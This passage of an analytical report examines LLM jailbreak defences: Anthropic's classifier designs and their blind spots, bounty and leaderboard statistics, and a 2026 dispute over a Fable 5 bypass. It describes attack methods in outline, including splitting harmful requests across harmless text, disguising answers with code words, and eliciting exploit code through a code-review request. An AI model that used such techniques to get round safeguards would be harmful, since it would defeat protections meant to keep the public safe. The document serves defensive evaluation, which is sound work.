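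Two kinds of attack got past this version. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model put them together. The input classifier misses the request because it never appears in one piece. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent words. The output classifier misses some of these answers because they make sense only to someone who has read the prompt.

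Neither idea was very new. Sharma and colleagues had already trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up codes, and some participants in the first bounty had tried splitting harmful tasks into parts. Both attacks look more like variants of known attacks than new families, yet they beat a system trained on so many disguises.

The attacks made the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions without any disguise, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined splitting and disguise. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers can look for disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

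Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then checks the answer together with the prompt while the model is writing. This makes a disguise easier to spot, because the prompt often contains the instructions for it. It also helps against reconstruction, because the model often reassembles the pieces into something that resembles the codes the classifier has learnt to block.

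The researchers took the kind of classifier they had been using for prompts and gave it the answers too, with no special training. Unlike a patch that adds examples of an attack, this fix removes a blind spot regardless of the attacker's wording, but it doesn't address requests spread across several accounts.

### Making the check cheap enough to use

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. To reduce this, Anthropic first screens all exchanges with a classifier about a third of its size, which sends only the exchanges it flags, about 10% of traffic, to the large one. The small classifier uses about 33% of the compute needed to run the large one on all traffic, and running the large one on a tenth of traffic adds 10%, for a total of about 43%. Newer models and other technical improvements increased the overall saving to a factor of 5.4.

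This arrangement, called a cascade, introduces another way to overfit. The researchers set the small classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. If an unfamiliar attack doesn't trigger the small classifier, it never reaches the large one, even if the large one would have detected it.

In the final system, an activation probe replaces the small classifier, which reduces computation. In the paper's example, which uses Google's open model Gemma 3, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

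Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless sentences, after which only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared beginning towards 50%, although there is nothing wrong with it. The researchers dealt with this by averaging the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time and giving the error at each position *t* the weight

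*wₜ* = exp(*zₜ*) ÷ Σₛ exp(*zₛ*)

where *zₜ* is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. High scores get most of the weight. The probe can therefore give the harmless beginning a low score at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange costs a lot. The averaging also stops a single odd token from causing a refusal.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happens in about 5.5% of traffic, a text classifier reads the exchange as well. The system then decides using

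final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining a probe with a text classifier works well because they make different mistakes. The pair did better than two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks the researchers had kept out of training. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on these test exchanges, which favours all the combinations slightly. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and text classifier, so the choice of weights can't explain much of the gain.

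Anthropic ran the final system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the month ending 1 January 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of requests. The rate was probably higher for scientists, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

### What the vulnerability counts show

The bounties gave Anthropic a way to compare four versions of the system. The rates and intervals below follow from the paper's counts.

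| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 3.5 |

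*Constitutional Classifiers++* concludes from the first two rows that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust, with fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query. The counts are too small to establish this. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A count of 13 is then consistent with a true average from 6.9 to 22.2, and a count of 2 with one from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by the number of queries gives the intervals in the table, and the first lies almost entirely within the second.

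Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so they should be compared directly. The exchange classifier received about 25% of the queries in the first two tests. If both systems were equally easy to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had about a 25% chance of being found in the exchange classifier. It would then have had two or fewer by chance about a quarter of the time.

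The evidence for an improvement is stronger if we combine the results for the three newer systems, all of which judge the answer together with the prompt. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Luck alone would produce a difference at least this favourable to the new design about 4% of the time.

Even this calculation overstates how certain the result is, because it treats queries as independent. A few skilled people probably found most of the vulnerabilities, so the result could change if one of them were absent. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Some of these changes should have helped participants, but the lower payments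 gave them less reason to report a partial jailbreak.

The number of queries isn't an ideal measure of effort either. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and sent about 198,000 queries, or nearly two a minute. Many of these were probably automated or slight variations on one another. A thousand careless queries make the system's rate look better without testing the system much.

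The only attack that got answers to all eight questions against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the one in the final system took 30. These times are self-reported and cover only a handful of attacks, but they give no sign that the later systems were harder for the best participants to break than the exchange classifier was.

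The paper's main claim about the final system is that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions. One attack got answers to at least six. It would count as universal under a looser definition in one of the paper's footnotes, which requires answers to only a majority of the questions.

### Experts outside the bounty

In the bounty, no attack on the two-stage cascade answered all eight questions. But according to another footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the cascade in its abstract as a production-grade defence and claims protection against universal jailbreaks based on more than 560,000 queries. Those queries were good evidence of what the people who sent them could do, but they didn't predict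 what more skilled attackers could do.

One reason may be money. The first bounty paid about $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or roughly $20 an hour, and most participants presumably earned much less than the top earners. Anyone with rare skills could probably earn more elsewhere. A working jailbreak could also be worth far more than $35,000 to a state or a criminal group. OpenAI's top reward for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards was lower still, at $25,000, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*.

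Sharma and colleagues also note that participants in the first bounty earned their reward as soon as an answer had half the detail of an unrestricted model's, so they had no reason to look for anything more powerful.

In other ways, bounties make the attacker's job easier. Participants learn how the system works and which of their answers passed, and nobody bans them for trying. A real attacker without expertise would struggle to tell a correct answer from a plausible one. So the bounties may overstate what a determined beginner could do and understate what an expert could do. Critics of safeguards built from past attacks would expect this pattern.

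Outside testers' successes may also stay private. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that non-disclosure agreements prevent researchers from publishing vulnerabilities and that developers have an incentive to play down how serious the findings are. Both have relevant experience, since Barton-Cooper has tried to report jailbreaks and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release. If they are right, the public record underrepresents successful attacks by experts.

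Some failures come from programming errors rather than from what a classifier has learnt. One report in the first bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists such errors among the lessons of deployment. It also warns that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may overfit to a limited set of cases, and recommends regular red-teaming by people.

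### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models for security risks. In December 2025, its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that its team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But some models are getting harder to jailbreak. The expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

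Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, gave what seem to be the underlying times in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. According to a summary of the talk (Davies, 2025), the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Seven hours of work is a serious obstacle for a casual user, but a professional could do it in one working day.

The ratio of 40 is also very uncertain if it comes from one search on each model, as it appears to. If finding a jailbreak were pure luck, with the same chance of success in every hour, the ratio of two search times would exceed *r* times its true value with probability 1/(1 + *r*). For *r* = 39, that probability is 2.5%, and the ratio is equally likely to fall below 1/39 of its true value. An observed ratio of 40 therefore gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 1,600 for the true ratio. Real searches depend on skill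 as well as luck, so this overstates the uncertainty. It is easier to believe that search times increased, since Computer Weekly reports that the institute saw them rise from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

These gains are uneven. Davies gave times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and found models that anyone can download about 15 times easier to break than models that stay on a company's servers. Capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, so developers can't expect models to be safer just because they are more capable. Davies attributed the improvement to engineering work, which fits the record of Anthropic's classifiers and suggests that protection is best in the areas developers have focused on most.

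The institute measured how often a model complies. It notes that these measurements don't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a beginner could use them.

Automation could reduce the hours of expert work needed to find an attack. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that got past the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 without starting from any attack written by a person. Defences that examine one interaction at a time have difficulty stopping this attack, so the institute recommended that developers monitor batches of queries for suspicious patterns.

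### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

Experts' search times are hard to compare across companies because each test uses different people and rules. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried to provide one by running the same attacks on the leading models of four companies.

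*AI Security Leaderboard* built its attacks by combining 67 techniques, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. FAR.AI tested 1,000 combinations that it drew at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

Each attack went through up to three rounds in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

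1. The researchers tried the attack on eight harmful requests, and kept it for the next round if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried it on 24 other requests, and again kept it if it worked on at least half.
3. They tried it on all 72 requests in the domain, and called it universal if it worked on three quarters of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
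|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs are lower limits, and all four assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes.

Expertise made a large difference even with familiar techniques. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert chose techniques that tend to work, without tailoring them to either model. Both kinds of attack did best in the same places, so FAR.AI concludes that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new ones.

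FAR.AI's researchers mostly avoided copying published prompts word for word, because they expected developers to have patched those. Instead, they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. The results for Grok and Gemini suggest that such variants of public attacks often still work at some companies.

A comparison of two versions of Grok suggests that protection can also be limited to one domain. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A safeguard that recognised the techniques would probably have reduced the number in every domain.

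### What zero successes in 1,500 attempts can show

The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are impressive, but they set only a loose limit on how common universal attacks are. If a share *p* of attacks like these were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,500 attempts would be (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.2%, so we can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 500 such attacks is universal.

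Many jailbreaks could still work, since 0.2% of 100 million combinations is 200,000. There may be none, but the test can't establish that. The calculation also pools the random and expert attacks. The 1,000 random attacks alone give a limit of about 0.3%.

FAR.AI's grading method makes the limit looser still. An automated judge decided whether each attack had worked, and a human check of 600 decisions found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes. An attack therefore had to work more than three quarters of the time to count as a universal jailbreak. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked 95% of the time would score about 73% and fall short. They can't have been spread that evenly, since hundreds of attacks on Grok and Gemini passed, but some attacks that would be useful to a criminal may still have counted as failures. FAR.AI acknowledges the missed successes but argues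 that they don't affect the ranking of the models.

The limit applies only to attacks of the same kind. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, because they cost too much to run at this scale. It says such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The earlier retests of academic defences showed that a good score on fixed attacks can mean little once an attacker adapts.

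FAR.AI also ran the same 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and found no universal jailbreak. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the AI Security Institute found one for the model's cyber safeguards, and that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests, so the results don't strictly conflict. But they are what we would expect if the safeguards blocked known techniques well and still had weaknesses an expert could find.

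A developer could score zero because its safeguards recognise harmful requests and answers in general, or because its staff trained them thoroughly on the techniques FAR.AI collected, most of which are public. FAR.AI credits more than a year of work on layered defences at both companies and says the current safeguards were also much more robust than earlier ones in other recent tests. That somewhat supports the first explanation, but a test of known techniques can't distinguish between the two.

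Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, developers should ensure that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets dangerous help. They can meet the standard with defences that other companies have described and already use. A model that passes may still be insecure, but a failure means that its developer hasn't applied the available lessons from past attacks. The immediate problem with Grok and Gemini was therefore that their developers had learned too little from those attacks.

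### Claims about newer models

Public rankings can change quickly after a result like this. The security company F5 (2026) runs its own leaderboard, where Claude Fable 5 entered at the top in August and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom. A later copy of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has Grok 4.7 in third place and Claude Fable 5.1 in seventh. SpaceXAI may have made real improvements quickly, which would fit FAR.AI's view that the weaknesses are fixable. But developers can also raise their scores on a public test by training on the kinds of attack it uses.

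OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures seem to describe the model's own refusals, before classifiers and account monitoring, which would explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly here and so well in FAR.AI's test of the complete product.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes two kinds of check on Astra. Regression tests repeat jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they no longer work, and new rounds of automated red-teaming look for others. A model could pass the regression tests by overfitting to the earlier jailbreaks. The automated red-teaming is better evidence about new attacks, but OpenAI's own models write the attacks, which is also a weakness of the GPT-Red tests. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider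 range of requests from users flagged as high-risk. This could help against an attacker whose individual messages look harmless, but only if something else about the account has already raised suspicion.

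## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and its repair, June to November 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic had to strengthen the model's safeguards to get it back on sale. Developers usually say little about such repairs, but in this case the government and Anthropic both argued their positions in public, and Anthropic published a success rate for the repair.

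### Release and suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

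The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic still expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and probably a universal one eventually. It planned to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find and to catch successful attacks through monitoring, so it kept customers' data for 30 days.

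Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the afternoon of 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. A few hours later it imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

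### The dispute over the bypass

According to Anthropic, the bypass was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. It later tested weaker models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

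The government's published case is less technical. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. An official told Axios that the administration considered other models less capable than Mythos and therefore not national security threats. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* makes a stronger claim, that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

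Officials also objected to Anthropic's behavior. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The news outlet Semafor reported a further motive for the controls, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not raise this when they discussed the jailbreak. If these were the main reasons for the controls, we can infer little from the government's decision about how serious the bypass was.

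Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and said the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, dozens of practitioners criticised the controls.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained did little harm, but weaker evidence about what else the same approach could have obtained. If the codebase contained only simple flaws, Fable 5 could have found only simple flaws, however much of its ability the bypass had unlocked. A better test would compare Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on software with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither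 Anthropic nor the officials who claimed the opposite described such a test.

The exploit code is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that the bypass only reached probably harmless requests that are blocked as a safety margin. Under the scheme Anthropic published in July, finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk, but developing exploits is high-risk, and the company says it blocks automatic exploit generation. By that standard, the classifiers seem to have missed something they were supposed to stop, even if the code was useless to an attacker.

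In the same scheme, finding a flaw is low-risk if widely available models could find it too, and high-risk if they couldn't. But a request to check code for flaws looks the same in both cases, and nobody knows how hard the flaws are to find until somebody has found them. A classifier that reads only the request therefore can't apply the distinction. A classifier that also reads the answer could try, but it would have to judge how hard the flaw was to find.

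The bypass doesn't fit easily on a scale from repeated attacks to new families of attack. The request seems to have needed little or no disguise. It got through because defenders and attackers want the same thing from the model, which is the general problem with expert misuse.

### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says that it stops "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, which Anthropic says is not detailed enough to help an attacker. (CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, which would mean at most a tenth as many misses, but Anthropic's own post doesn't support that.)

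The wording suggests that the test used repeats of the original attack, perhaps with some close variants. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts there were, whether they involved different software, or whether the test prompts were separate from the training data. Even a million such attempts without a miss wouldn't show how the classifier handles a different approach. In the patching experiments described earlier, retraining on one example worked far better on repeats than on variants, so we should expect the 99% figure to fall if someone pursues the same goal in another way.

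The repair seems to cover more than Amazon's exact prompts. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which a filter that recognised only Amazon's wording would rarely do. The classifier must therefore respond to something that Amazon's prompts share with a lot of ordinary programming. This breadth probably helps against rewordings of the same request, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier would stop an attacker who hides the request or spreads the work over several accounts.

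Anthropic gave no figure for how much the repair worsened the model for harmless users, which makes the 99% hard to interpret. According to The Record, Moussouris had argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse for legitimate security work. The side effects Anthropic reported are consistent with her argument.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining that the model restricted coding tasks more than before and censored basic biology questions. The coding complaints fit Anthropic's warning. The biology complaints probably have another cause, because the new classifier was for cybersecurity. It is therefore hard to judge one filter from users' complaints about the whole product.

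When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer whose harmless request sets off the filter therefore still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic said could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Unless its own safeguards block the request, someone who repeats Amazon's request may get much the same help as before. The repair makes sense as a way to keep people from using Fable 5's additional ability, but it does little to keep them from getting the particular answers in the report. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that those answers were never dangerous.

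### Who checked the repair

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong".

CAISI is a credible tester. It had examined several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on earlier models, and Anthropic has acknowledged that government red-teamers found vulnerabilities in them before and after deployment. CAISI also belongs to the department that had just restricted the model, so it had no obvious reason to favor the company.

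However, CAISI's verdict doesn't help much in judging the repair. CAISI apparently gave the same praise to the old safeguards, which had let the bypass through, so readers can't tell from it how much the new classifier improved them. Anthropic also relayed the verdict to the public without the attacks, success rates or false positive rates behind it. The omission may not have been Anthropic's choice. *AISN #75*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, notes that officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop making its evaluations of AI models public.

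Outside researchers usually have even less influence over repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI companies dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks, decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act on any particular finding. In this case, the government forced Anthropic to quickly repair a bypass that the company considered minor. Anthropic has since promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing whenever it responds to a significant jailbreak. It also opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

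### After the return

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it would refine the new classifier over the following weeks to reduce false positives. Such changes can also let more attacks through, so the 99% figure applies only to the classifier as it stood on 30 June.

Later public tests don't show how well the repair has lasted. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's July test found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but red-teamers hadn't found one before launch either. A bypass as narrow as Amazon's would not have counted in either test. In December, Gray Swan (2026), a company that runs red-teaming competitions, launched a public tracker of AI risks with initial results for a successor, Fable 5.2. The result it announced for that model concerned reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, so it is not evidence about the June filter.

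### Rating the severity of jailbreaks

The two sides had argued about whether the bypass was serious without any agreed definition of "serious". Anthropic outlined a rating system on 30 June and published a fuller draft within days, while working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft combines four scores:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
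- Breadth: how many kinds of target or task the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

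Amazon's bypass would get level 0 if Anthropic's account is right, since other models could do the same things. It would probably score high on the last two factors, because asking a model to fix some code takes no special skill, but those scores wouldn't count. If the bypass opened all of Mythos's abilities, as Fox Business reported, it would be near the top of the scale. The framework therefore wouldn't have settled the argument in June, but it would have shown both sides that they needed to test how much the technique could unlock.

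In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, published version 1.0 of a very similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from zero to three:

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
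| Capability scope | One fixed action or target | Unrelated categories of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

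Adding the scores can give a rare, powerful attack the same total as a weaker one. A jailbreak that gives a skilled group everything an unguarded model can do, but takes months to find and needs an expert to operate, could score three, three, zero and zero. One that gives novices a moderate advantage on a few tasks could score one, one, two and two, which also adds up to six. The Forum partly corrects for this by setting a minimum and maximum final rating based on the capability gain.

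Both frameworks measure capability gain against whatever else is available at the time. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This comparison is sensible for deciding what to repair first. But it also means that a jailbreak's rating can fall because another company has released a capable model with weak safeguards, even though the safeguard that failed has not improved.

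Neither framework, as published or reported, scores whether a repair generalises. In Anthropic's draft, repairs affect the rating only when no quick one is available, which is a reason to raise the level. Breadth and scope count the tasks that one technique unlocks, but judging a repair requires knowing how many other techniques still unlock the same task after the first one stops working. A developer could completely block a critical jailbreak and leave a dozen variants open, each of which would need its own report and rating.

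### How much weight one case can bear

Red-teamers spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but outsiders reported a narrow bypass two days after its release. The absence of a universal jailbreak therefore does not prove that a safeguard is secure, and Anthropic had said in advance that narrow ones would be found. The red-teamers may have seen similar behaviour and considered it harmless.

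This case can't show how often bypasses occur or how serious they usually are. Anthropic says that people had disclosed other potential jailbreaks of Fable 5 by 12 June, and that all of them were harmless or minor. This one became widely known because Amazon reported it to the government, which then acted, so it is a poor sample of jailbreaks. Its repair is even less typical, since few developers have to fix a safeguard while their best model is off the market.

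Those circumstances also gave Anthropic a strong reason to concentrate on one technique. Sacks had said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, so the company had to show above all that Amazon's method no longer worked. A patch could block that method and generalise to other attacks either well or hardly at all, and the 99% figure is compatible with both. To tell which kind of patch Anthropic made, one would need to know how often each version of the safeguards blocked attacks that weren't in Amazon's report and how many harmless requests each refused. CAISI tested both versions and may already have those results.
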